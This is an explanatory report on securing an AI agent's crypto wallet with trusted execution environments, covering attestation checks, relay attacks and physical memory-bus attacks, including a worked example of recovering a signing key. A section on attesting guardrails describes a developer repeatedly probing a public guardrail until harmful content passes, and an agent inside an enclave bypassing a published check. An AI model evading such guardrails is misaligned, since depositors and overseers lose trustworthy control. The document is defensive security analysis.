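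One remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can go up but never down. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a check in which the program saves the counter's value with its state, then compares the saved value with the counter after a restart. If the saved value is lower, the state has been rolled back to an older copy.

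Suitable hardware counters are hard to find. According to *CRISP* (2024), Intel offered counters for SGX on some processors, but their speed and usage limits made them impractical. The counters in Trusted Platform Modules, which are common security chips, are slow and wear out quickly. Some flash storage has a faster, longer-lasting counter, but a developer can't add a chip to a rented cloud server, and Nitro's Secure Module has no persistent counter.

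Another remedy is to keep copies of the state on several machines. Chu and colleagues' system, Rollbaccine, copies disk writes to backup machines and restores the latest state after a rollback, without changes to the application. It added at most 19% overhead in most tests. In a mail-server test that often forced data to disk, the throughput overhead was 71% and latency rose 2.7-fold. A signer must also save every change immediately, but the delay hardly matters for a few payments a day. Because the signer has only one number to protect, a small counter service would be simpler than copying a disk. Different operators should run the machines, because a single operator controlling them all might be able to reset them together.

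The third option is to hold the money in a smart contract that enforces the limit. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a policy contract that records how much an agent has spent today and blocks anything over its allowance. The blockchain's nodes keep the total, so neither a restored file nor a second copy of the signer can change it. The paper gives a design and a security argument but no tests.

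| Where the total is kept | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | Slow or short-lived on common chips, and often unavailable on cloud servers | Tied to one machine |
| Several machines | Extra servers and a short delay for each payment | One operator might control them all |
| Smart contract | A higher fee for each payment | Bugs in the contract, and whoever can change it |

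The contract is the best choice for this wallet, because it also protects the money if somebody copies the key. The thief could take only $5,000 a day while the reviewer arranged for a new key. A limit inside the enclave applies only at signing, and ordinary Ethereum transactions don't expire, so a developer could collect $5,000 of signed transfers a day for ten days and then broadcast all $50,000 together. The contract would count the transfers when they executed and allow only $5,000 that day.

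A contract can also check the outcome of a trade. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that conditions can change between the signer's check and the transaction's execution, for example if the owner of an exchange contract replaces its code. In Ghosh's system, a program beside the key simulates the transaction and works out the lowest acceptable result. The wallet's contract then cancels the whole transaction if the actual result is worse.

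In Ghosh's tests, the system prevented 131 of 140 harmful scenarios (93.6%) and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. A fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients prevented 71.4% of the harmful scenarios, and simulation without the contract's check prevented 57.9%. The nine harmful scenarios that the system missed were all slow drains, in which each of many trades lost about 1.8%. In each drain, a $5,000 limit on total losses kept the attacker's gain below $4,800. Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, so these percentages are not estimates of how it would perform against real attackers.

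The contract's checks added a median of 41,100 gas (Ethereum's unit of computation), an increase of 46%. That costs about $1 at Ghosh's example prices, and checking a simple daily total would probably cost less. His system doesn't cover messages such as permits, so the signer still has to refuse those.

### What the host can tell the enclave

The signer can reach the outside world only through the parent instance, whose administrator can delay, drop or replace messages. Encrypted connections prevent most tampering. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining them with certificate pinning, where the program accepts only a certificate specified in its code. The administrator can then block an outside service but can't impersonate it.

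The limit resets every day, so the signer needs a clock that the host can't set. Otherwise, the host could move the clock forward by a day and give the agent another $5,000. Chu and colleagues note that protection against rollback doesn't solve this. On Nitro, the signer can request a new attestation document and use its timestamp, which AWS signs. A spending contract avoids the problem by using the blockchain's time.

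False blockchain data can also cause losses. For example, if the host reports that a successful payment failed, the agent could try again and pay the supplier twice. The signer can prevent this by giving the retry the same nonce, a transaction number that Ethereum accepts only once per account. To check balances and contract records, the signer could include a light client, a small program that checks the network's signatures on recent blocks and a proof that the record belongs to one of them. The host could still supply a genuine but old block, so the signer has to compare the block's time with a trusted clock.

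If the data provider signs each market price along with a timestamp, the host can't alter either undetected, and the agent can reject old prices. A signature doesn't make the price correct, so comparing prices from several independent providers is safer. The agent's reasoning needs this protection as much as the signer does, because an agent that sees a false price may request a bad trade that complies with every payment rule.

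### Attesting that a guardrail ran

Depositors may also want evidence that the agent's requests went through a particular safety check. Jin and colleagues built a system on Nitro to provide it. The enclave starts with a public program that contains a guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent. For each response, the program requests an attestation that includes a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply.

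The team tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added about 100 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one but still only about $1,700 a year. The server was an M5 instance, a type for which AWS lists no memory encryption, so a wallet developer shouldn't copy that part of the setup.

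These tests covered tampering with the evidence, not whether the guardrail made good decisions. One of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the team's evaluation. Its code is public, so a dishonest developer can also keep testing harmful content against it until some gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore say developers shouldn't advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

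The same method could show that the wallet's payment request passed a published check. But if the private agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass that check without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues recommend letting the developer load only prompts that can't execute as code. If the wallet also has a separate signer, the agent can't change the signer's rules even if it takes over its own enclave.

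## Checking the claim from outside

Suppose someone is deciding whether to put $20,000 into the $250,000 wallet. The developer has chosen the more careful option at each step. A small signer runs in a Nitro enclave, a separate KMS derives the wallet key and releases it only to approved code, and a smart contract holds the money and enforces the $5,000 limit. If the KMS nodes run on Intel TDX, the depositor has to check two programs, the signer using AWS's signature and the KMS using Intel's.

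The checks test the four conditions behind the claim: the key was generated inside the trusted execution environment, it cannot be exported, it is released only to approved code, and the hardware is sound. Because the KMS calculates the wallet key from its own root key, the key's origin depends on the KMS's code as well as the signer's.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

For each program, the depositor needs the attestation from the day the key was created, as evidence of its origin, and one from today, which shows that approved code is running now. Software can do the first three checks in seconds, but reading the code and the release rule can take days.

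| Check | What a failure looks like | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The certificates lead to AWS, Intel or AMD | The chain ends at an unknown root, or a signature doesn't match | Sound hardware |
| 2. The certificates are still valid and the firmware is current | A certificate on the revocation list, or a status such as OutOfDate | Sound hardware |
| 3. Debug mode is off | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 are all zeros on Nitro, or the debug flag is on in a TDX quote | Sound hardware, no export |
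| 4. A new build gives the same measurements | Different hashes, or a build that nobody else can complete | Key generated inside, no export (by identifying the code) |
| 5. The attestation contains the wallet's public key and the challenge | A different key, an empty field or an old challenge | Key generated inside |
| 6. The code has no path for exporting or importing a key | A function that prints, returns or accepts a private key | Key generated inside, no export |
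| 7. No operator can change the release rule alone | A single owner, or a function that avoids the delay | Release only to approved code |

The depositor should download the root certificate from AWS or Intel, not from the developer, who could supply a false root with a matching chain. The last certificate in a Nitro chain expires within hours, so the wallet's first attestation will look expired. A verifier has to check whether the certificates were valid at the time stated in the attestation. This is safe only if a blockchain record shows that the attestation existed then, because otherwise someone who later obtained the key for an expired certificate could backdate a forgery.

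Comparing measurements doesn't require special hardware. zkSecurity describes a tool, dstack-mr, that computes the expected TDX registers on an ordinary computer. However, matching hashes help only if they cover every component. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a critical August 2026 advisory for Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems. The policies Contrast generated didn't detect all substituted images.

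Their list also includes a verifier for the Cocos AI platform that could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data. Such evidence has a valid hardware signature but isn't tied to a particular key. For this wallet, the depositor also has to check that the spending contract accepts payments only from the attested key. The attestation doesn't protect the deposit if the contract also accepts a second key from the developer's laptop.

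A reader can look for an export path by following the private key from the function that creates or receives it to every function that uses it. In the signer, the key should go only to the signing library. The KMS needs more attention because it is designed to export keys to approved signers and new KMS nodes. The reader has to confirm that it checks each recipient's attestation before sending a key. Depositors who can't read code have to rely on a reviewer, who should publish the exact version they read and the measurements they got from building it.

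The release rule's history matters as much as its current state. Suppose the developer was the contract's only owner for its first week, approved a version that printed the key, ran it once, removed it from the list and then handed control to the timelock. The rule would now look fine, but the developer would still have the key. The blockchain records every approval and change of owner, so the depositor can find each version that could have run, then build and read it. AWS also logs changes to a key policy, but it shows the log only to the account holder, here the developer.

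### Intel's TCB status values

The certificate that comes with an Intel quote contains security version numbers for the platform's components, and a TDX quote adds numbers for the TDX module. The verifier downloads an Intel-signed list of TCB levels for that processor family. Each level has minimum version numbers, a status and the identifiers of any security advisories that apply. The verifier starts at the newest level and moves down until it finds one where the platform meets every minimum. The status of that level is the platform's TCB status.

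| Status | Meaning | Sensible response from a depositor |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest required updates | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Updates are current, but a known flaw also requires protection in the enclave's own software | Accept if the build includes that protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Updates are current, but a hardware setting may leave a known flaw open | Accept only with evidence of the setting |
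| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems apply | Require both |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a security update | Reject |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | It lacks an update and may also have an unsafe setting | Reject |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers the platform trustworthy | Reject |

A platform can pass while it still needs mitigations because firmware updates can't fix every flaw. For example, load value injection, an attack on SGX published in 2020, requires developers to compile enclave code with extra barrier instructions. Intel's list covers the platform but not how the developer compiled the program, so an affected processor has the status SWHardeningNeeded even when its enclave includes the barriers. A verifier that rejects this status would exclude sound programs, but ignoring the status could let in an unprotected program. The depositor therefore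 has to look up the advisory and then check the build instructions.

Intel also publishes the list in an early and a standard version. The standard version, which tools normally use, comes out later to give hosts time to install updates. During that period, a machine with a publicly known flaw can still have the status UpToDate, so the early version is a better choice for cautious depositors.

They should also check the wallet's original quote against the current list. If the status is now OutOfDate, the machine had a flaw when the key was created, and someone may have copied the key before the host installed the fix. This doesn't prove theft, but it is a good reason to ask for a new key. Even a good result can't rule out theft, because the machine may have had a flaw that is still unknown, or the quote may be forged.

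AMD has no equivalent set of status values, so the verifier compares the version numbers in an SEV-SNP report with minimums from AMD's security bulletins. On Nitro, which reports no platform version, check 2 covers only the certificates.

### Why a debug enclave reports zeros

A Nitro enclave in debug mode lets the parent instance read its console output, which helps developers find errors. If an error message contained a private key, the developer could read it. A debug enclave's attestation document still has a valid AWS signature and certificate chain, but its PCR values are all zeros. No real image has a hash of 48 zero bytes, so a verifier that compares PCR0 with the expected value will reject a debug enclave without needing a separate test for debug mode.

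This protection doesn't work if the verifier skips the comparison or takes the expected values from a test file that contains zeros. A safe verifier rejects an all-zero PCR0 even if it is configured to expect one. It shouldn't apply this rule to every register, because PCR8 is also all zeros in a production enclave if the image is unsigned.

On TDX, the measurements look normal even in debug mode, so software can miss the debug flag. zkSecurity's audit of dstack included a medium-severity finding about incomplete debug checks in Phala's quote-checking library.

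### Checks by a person, a hosted service or a smart contract

A person can do all seven checks, using software for the certificates and hashes. The *Vitra / TEEKit* project has a library that checks Intel quotes in a web browser, up to Intel's root certificate. But if the developer serves the page that runs the library, they could make it show a green tick whatever the quote contains. The project suggests putting the page on a host where nobody can change its content. A depositor could also run their own copy of the library.

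A hosted verification service checks the evidence and returns a signed token with the result. It can track revocations and new firmware for the depositor and compare the measurements with expected values, but it can't determine whether the code behind those values is safe. According to TEEKit's documentation, cloud providers don't disclose how they run their checks, so the depositor can't tell whether a given service tests the debug flag or accepts SWHardeningNeeded.

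A smart contract applies the same public rule to everyone. The spending contract could, for example, reject any signing key that lacks a valid attestation, but someone still has to choose which measurements and statuses it accepts. Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Attestation*, which documents contracts for checking Intel quotes, lists the TCB status and advisory identifiers among the results. The contract that receives these results needs its own rules for handling them.

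The depositor should also check who controls the verifier. An audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a system whose owner manages a list of permitted callers. The system can run either a full check with Automata's library or a quicker one that uses cached data. Caching saves money, but cached results need an expiry date, or the contract might keep accepting a platform after Intel has revoked it.

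On-chain checks use a lot of gas because the contract has to parse certificates and verify several signatures. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a forum post, attributes part of the gas use to Ethereum's lack of built-in support for P-256, the elliptic curve in Intel's signatures. Nitro uses the larger P-384 curve. Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations* describes optimizations that reduced gas use from 400 million to 150 million, followed by further reductions.

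Zero-knowledge proofs make the check much cheaper. Someone runs the verification program off-chain and produces a short mathematical proof that the program accepted the attestation, so the contract has to check only the proof. Espresso's *ZK Attestation Verification* describes this approach for Nitro. Automata's software prepares the inputs, and an outside network called Succinct generates the proof. Automata Network offers the same approach for Intel quotes, with proofs that take two to five minutes. For comparison, *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) measured the cost of checking an SGX quote directly with Automata's contracts.

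| Method | Gas | Cost at Espresso's January 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Intel quote checked directly, Automata's estimate | About 4 million | About $7 |
| SGX quote checked directly, measured in the rollup study | 8.0 million, or 12.55 million for the whole transaction | About $13, or $21 |
| Intel quote with a proof | 300,000 | About $0.50, plus the proof |
| Nitro document checked directly | 63 million | About $103 |
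| Nitro document with a proof | 260,000 to 270,000 | About $0.44, plus $0.13 for the proof |

These costs are based on a fee of 0.53 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and an ether price of $3,091. At 20 gwei, which Ethereum has often exceeded, checking a Nitro document directly would cost almost $3,900. The 63 million figure is for a contract that hasn't checked any of the certificates before.

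Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in December 2025 changed the comparison. Espresso reports that gas cost changes made direct Nitro checks infeasible on the networks it serves on top of Ethereum. Fusaka also limited a single transaction to about 16.8 million gas, so a direct check on Ethereum would need several transactions. But it added built-in support for P-256, which should make Intel quotes cheaper to check than older figures suggest.

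Using a proof means trusting more software, because a bug in the proof system could let the contract accept a false result. The prover can withhold a proof, but it shouldn't be able to make a bad attestation pass. For this wallet, an on-chain check with a proof makes sense when the spending contract registers a new signing key. Each check would cost less than a dollar. People would still have to review the code and release rule.

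### Relay and diversion attacks on attested connections

Some programs use attestation to protect a connection rather than a wallet key. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, starts with a handshake in which the client and server agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds evidence that the server is an approved enclave. The difficulty is showing that the enclave described in the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection.

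In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from a genuine enclave but ends up sending its secrets to an attacker. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, outlines a version that works when the report data contains the server's temporary public key:

1. The attacker gets a copy of the enclave's temporary TLS private key.
2. The client tries to connect to the enclave, but the attacker intercepts the connection and contacts the enclave instead.
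3. The enclave returns genuine evidence that contains its temporary public key.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the client and signs the client's handshake with the copied private key.
5. The client accepts the evidence and encrypts its secrets with keys that the attacker knows.

If the report data contains only a random number from the client, an attacker can forward that number to a genuine enclave and return the enclave's evidence over their own connection, without needing a stolen key.

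A diversion attack sends the client to a different machine, which may run the approved code while an attacker physically controls it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion matters only if physical attacks on that machine are feasible. It proposes evidence that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organization, a form of custody endorsement.

Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. Four put a single value in the report data: a random number from the TLS handshake, a separate random number for the attestation, a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message (the early exporter), or the server's temporary public key. The other three combined the attestation's random number with the early exporter, the public key, or both. Contrast and Cocos AI both used that number and the public key.

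The researchers modeled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They assumed that the attacker might have the temporary private key. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. Their test was whether the client and the enclave always share the same secret when the client accepts the enclave's evidence. They applied it at three levels:

1. The shared secret from the initial key exchange.
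2. The client's handshake key, which encrypts the client's last handshake message.
3. The client's application key, which encrypts the data it sends afterwards.

A method that passes at one level also passes at the levels before it. Clients need level 3 because their secrets travel at that level, but Sardar concludes that evidence sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most.

The findings led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both TDX and SEV-SNP. An attacker must first extract the temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack, which exploits instructions the processor runs speculatively. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as local and highly complex.

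Sardar and colleagues compare that score with lower scores for several TEE hardware attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is somewhat misleading. Two physical attacks in their table have no score because the chip makers consider them out of scope, and such attacks are one way to get the key that the attack on attested TLS needs. The protocol flaw is better established. A security conference accepted the underlying paper after peer review, and Sardar and colleagues say others have reproduced the results.

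### Proposed repairs

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake and including a secret from the finished connection in the evidence. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, each with its own secret, so evidence from one doesn't match the other. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach. Privasys switched to it in September.

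Cocos AI changed its protocol instead. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic say the new version achieves level 2 binding and fixes the reported vulnerability. By Sardar's analysis, level 2 binding isn't enough, because the client sends its secrets encrypted under the level 3 key.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose TLSLatch, which attests where the server's temporary key-exchange value came from. It blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds and doesn't require changes to existing applications. *TEE Anchor* relies on its organizational endorsement here too. The endorsement helps only if the organization prevents physical attacks, and it wouldn't stop someone who got the TLS key through a software bug.

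### Whether a relay attack matters for a wallet key

A relay attack doesn't affect the depositor's main decision, because the attestation identifies a wallet key and the depositor sends money to a contract that accepts only that key. An attacker who relays the evidence has to pass on the genuine public key, because any other key won't match the report data. The depositor can therefore check the attestation equally well no matter who delivers it.

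A variation on the diversion attack is more dangerous. Anyone can run the published signer in their own Nitro enclave and get a genuine attestation with the expected PCR0 but a different wallet key. If the signer reads the release contract's address from an unmeasured setting, an impostor can point it at a contract they own. They could then collect deposits through a fake website and use their contract to approve a signer version that prints the key. To prevent this, the developer should put the release contract's address in the measured code, and depositors should check that the address matches the contract whose rule they read.

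The connection does matter when the KMS sends the wallet key to the signer, because a successful relay there could give the attacker the key. According to zkSecurity, dstack's certificates tie the quote to a TLS public key, so someone with the matching private key might be able to impersonate the signer. But an attacker who can extract that private key from the enclave's memory can probably extract the wallet key too, so the relay usually adds little risk.

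Including a connection's own shared secret in the attestation evidence would better protect the delivery of the wallet key if only the TLS certificate's private key had leaked, for example through weak random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

Depositors also have to protect the instructions they send to the signer, such as the address for future withdrawals. If they register the address over a vulnerable connection, an attacker who intercepts it could replace it with the attacker's own. Depositors can avoid this by registering the address on the blockchain in a transaction signed with their own wallet, then checking the recorded address before they deposit.

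## Attacks by someone with access to the machine

All seven checks on the $250,000 wallet can pass even if someone has opened a server and fitted an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The board can record or interfere with the encrypted data that passes through it. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks of this kind on server TEEs, and none needed more than about $1,000 of equipment.

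### Why servers encrypt memory in a predictable way

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. To avoid this, the processor would have to mix a new value into every write, such as an incremented counter, and store that value to decrypt the data later. It would also have to detect when someone had replaced a block and its counter with old copies.

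Early SGX processors used their tree of counters to vary the ciphertext and check that data was current, but the method scales badly. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and each block needs its own counter. The processor has no room for that many, so most of them are stored in the same memory they protect, and reading one block of data can mean reading several more to check its counter. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains Intel's switch to deterministic encryption as a way to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Cloud customers could then run whole databases and virtual machines inside a TEE, but the processor no longer varied the ciphertext or checked that data was current.

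Because the encryption is deterministic, someone who only watches the memory bus can tell when a value repeats. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, the watcher can't decrypt it but can see whether it has changed, and after learning one answer can recognize it again. Wilke's doctoral thesis on server TEEs shows that monitoring ciphertexts for changes in this way leaks information about the underlying data.

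The lack of freshness helps an attacker who can also interfere with the bus. If the board returns an old block, or stops a new one from reaching memory, the processor decrypts the old data without detecting the change. Blocking the write that updates the signer's daily total could reset it, much as restoring an old file does, though a spending contract would still enforce the limit.

Neither kind of attack breaks the AES cipher or reveals the memory encryption key.

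### How one watched signature reveals the key

Signing keys are especially vulnerable to someone who watches the memory bus. Each signature uses a secret number *k*, called a nonce (unrelated to the transaction number of the same name). To sign, the program multiplies a fixed point on the elliptic curve by *k*. Many programs speed this up by splitting *k* into short pieces and using each piece to look up a value in a precomputed table.

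If each piece has four bits, the table has only 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* has 64 pieces. An attacker who has worked out what each entry looks like when encrypted can see which one the program selects each time and recover *k* piece by piece. Good signing libraries use constant-time code, which touches memory in the same pattern whatever the secret is. This hides the secret from someone who sees only timings and addresses, but not from someone who also sees the encrypted values.

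One leaked *k* is enough to calculate the private key. The signing formula, with *n* as the fixed prime number, is

*s* = *k*⁻¹ · (*z* + *r* · *d*) mod *n*

Here *z* is again the hash of the message and *d* the private key. The term *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *n*. Everything except *k* and *d* is public, so anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula:

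*d* = *r*⁻¹ · (*s* · *k* − *z*) mod *n*

Small numbers show how it works. Take *n* = 19, *d* = 7, *k* = 5, *r* = 4 and *z* = 3. (In a real signature *r* depends on *k*, but here it is simply given.) The inverse of 5 is 4, because 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 1. The signer calculates

*s* = 4 × (3 + 4 × 7) = 124, which leaves a remainder of 10

The attacker sees *r* = 4, *s* = 10 and *z* = 3, and has learned from the memory bus that *k* = 5. The inverse of 4 is 5, so

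*d* = 5 × (10 × 5 − 3) = 235, which leaves a remainder of 7

The result is the private key. A computer can calculate it in a fraction of a second, even though *n* has 78 digits for an Ethereum key. The attacker needs only one signature, compared with two when a signer repeats *k*.

The same formula applies to the keys behind Intel's quotes, because Intel uses the same signature method on a different curve.

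### Four attacks in a year

| Attack | Platforms | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers got | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The memory slots | An SGX attestation key | About 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Read and write access to SGX memory; corrupted or replayed memory on SEV-SNP | Starts at the flip of a switch, once the board is in place |
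| TEE.fail (October 2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A memory slot and the operating system's kernel | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; application keys on Intel and AMD | About three minutes |
| DDRop (September 2026) | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | Access to a protected machine's memory and a forged measurement, both on TDX | Minutes to install the board |

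WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, was a passive attack, in which the board read memory traffic without altering it. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, describes it as extracting cryptographic keys directly from that traffic. The 45-minute figure comes from a short news summary, Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, so it is a rough guide at best. According to the same summary, the stolen key let an attacker impersonate genuine hardware and decrypt contract data on networks such as Phala and Secret.

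Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which used an active board. The board behaved normally until a switch made it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel accepts that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that both attacks can reach SGX attestation keys. An attacker with that much access doesn't need to reconstruct a nonce from encrypted fragments.

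The KU Leuven team had published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, which Intel and AMD blocked with software fixes. The team presents Battering RAM as evidence that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

### What TEE.fail extracted

The 2025 attacks on DDR4 did not affect the newest servers, since TDX machines use DDR5. TEE.fail, from the WireTap group, extended the attacks to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of monitoring a memory bus at about $170,000, most of the $250,000 in the wallet. They did it for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment. The attacker also has to change the server's operating system kernel, which a host administrator can already do. An account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* puts the attack time at three minutes, presumably not counting the time to build and fit the equipment.

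The researchers mainly targeted an Intel enclave that certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. They recovered its private key by observing a single signing operation. With this key, they could certify their own attestation keys and use those to sign quotes for any program, even on a computer with no TEE protection. The machine they took the key from had the status UpToDate, so a depositor who followed every step of the firmware check would have accepted it.

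The team then tried the forged evidence on real software. They broke the protection of applications that rely on dstack, the framework that would release the wallet's key in the running example. They also presented an attestation from a different computer's Nvidia processor as their own, which matters to anyone seeking evidence that an agent's language model runs in a protected GPU. Finally, they showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a system that assembles Ethereum blocks inside TDX, could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users for profit without being detected.

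Two other attacks didn't use a stolen attestation key. On Secret, a network for private smart contracts, all validators share one master key. The researchers extracted one node's private key from its enclave's memory traffic and used it to get the master key, which ended confidentiality for the whole network. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't cover the memory bus.

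The OpenSSL case is the closest to an agent's wallet. The signing key leaked even though the library used constant-time code and the processor was current. A developer can make this attack harder by masking secret values with fresh random data before they reach memory, so that the ciphertexts don't repeat. But the developer can't rewrite Intel's own enclaves, and masking does little against an attacker who can read the decrypted memory.

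### What DDRop changed

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an active board for DDR5 memory that drops selected writes without the processor detecting it. The board runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus, which an alert operator might notice. After one visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else in software.

On TDX, the researchers used the dropped writes to attack page tables, which determine the physical memory that each virtual machine can reach. Only Intel's trusted firmware should be able to change these tables. When the firmware clears a new page table, the board drops the writes, and data that the attacker prepared earlier stays in place. The attacker's virtual machine can then map any physical address in the server.

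From there, they demonstrated two further attacks:

1. **Debug mode on someone else's machine.** The attacker overwrites the victim's encrypted settings. The data decrypts to random noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching the debug flag on. The host then copies the victim's memory in readable form and restores the original settings. A quote requested before or after looks normal.
2. **A false measurement for the attacker's machine.** The attacker starts a virtual machine with a back door, then replaces its launch measurement with that of an approved program. Intel's firmware puts the false value in a valid report.

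TDX's default mode is called logical integrity. Its stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication code to each block of memory. The second attack works in both modes because the attacker's machine alters data encrypted under its own key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the debug attack and reading a victim's memory work only in the default mode.

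A developer who runs the signer on TDX should use cryptographic integrity, because the default mode leaves the wallet key open to copying. Even with that setting, an attacker can pass off a different program as the signer without touching the signer's server.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but they report forged attestation evidence only for Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited. This difference doesn't justify moving the wallet to AMD, because TEE.fail had already extracted signing keys there.

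### Stealing the wallet key or the attestation key

These attacks can hurt depositors in two quite different ways.

| | Theft of the wallet key | Theft of an attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Machine the thief has to attack | The one that runs the signer, or a key store that can derive the key | Any machine of an accepted type, including one the thief bought |
| What the thief can do with it | Sign transfers straight away | Make an ordinary computer look like an enclave |
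| What the thief still has to do | Nothing | Get a key store to release a secret, or get people to trust a false wallet |
| Who can lose money | This wallet's depositors | Users of every service that accepts the forged quotes |

A developer with a stolen Intel attestation key could generate a wallet key on a laptop, put its hash in a forged quote and publish the quote with legitimate source code. Depositors who rebuilt the code would find that its measurement and the wallet's public key both matched the quote. They couldn't tell from the quote that no enclave had ever held the key.

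An outsider would more likely attack the key store. dstack's simpler KMS setup gives a full copy of the root key to each new node that passes attestation. If that KMS accepted any valid Intel quote, an attacker could forge one on their own machine, join as a node and receive the root key. They could then calculate every wallet's private key derived from it, without physical access to the servers that run those wallets.

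An attacker can use DDRop's false measurement in the same way without learning an attestation key. But the attacker has to keep using the machine with the board in it, whereas someone who steals an attestation key can copy it and use it anywhere.

Each Intel provisioning key comes with a certificate for one particular platform. A thief who has the key can lie about which program is running, but the forged quote can still be traced to the platform the key came from. A verifier that accepts only listed machines will therefore reject the forgery unless the key was stolen from one of those machines.

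### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but say physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products protect against. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption gives no integrity or anti-replay protection against someone with physical access, and Intel (2025) says TEE.fail doesn't change this position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

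This is a fair description of what they sold, since both had published these limits years earlier. But it is hard to reconcile with the Confidential Computing Consortium's broader scope and with how crypto networks use TEEs. Many of these networks let anyone with a valid quote join, wherever the machine is, and present the hardware as the reason nobody has to trust the machine's operator.

No firmware update is coming, which is the most important consequence for depositors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors through microcode, the low-level code that a processor can load as an update. SC Media likewise reports that a simple software patch for DDRop isn't feasible. An Intel machine can have every available update, and therefore a good TCB status, and still be vulnerable to every attack that works on its type of memory. Depositors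 therefore need another source of evidence about physical access.

### Evidence of who has the machine

A custody endorsement is meant to provide that evidence. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed TEE.fail, TEE projects began adopting location checks. They describe a basic check that confirms the machine is in a secure cloud environment, and a stricter one that lists individual processors in secure locations and withholds secrets from all others.

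With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a machine's owner, such as a cloud company, signs a record that ties its name to the identity of a particular platform. A verifier compares that identity with that of the platform that produced the quote and learns which company claims the machine. The scheme is only useful where owners issue these records, and according to the Ritual author, Google's TDX machines came without one.

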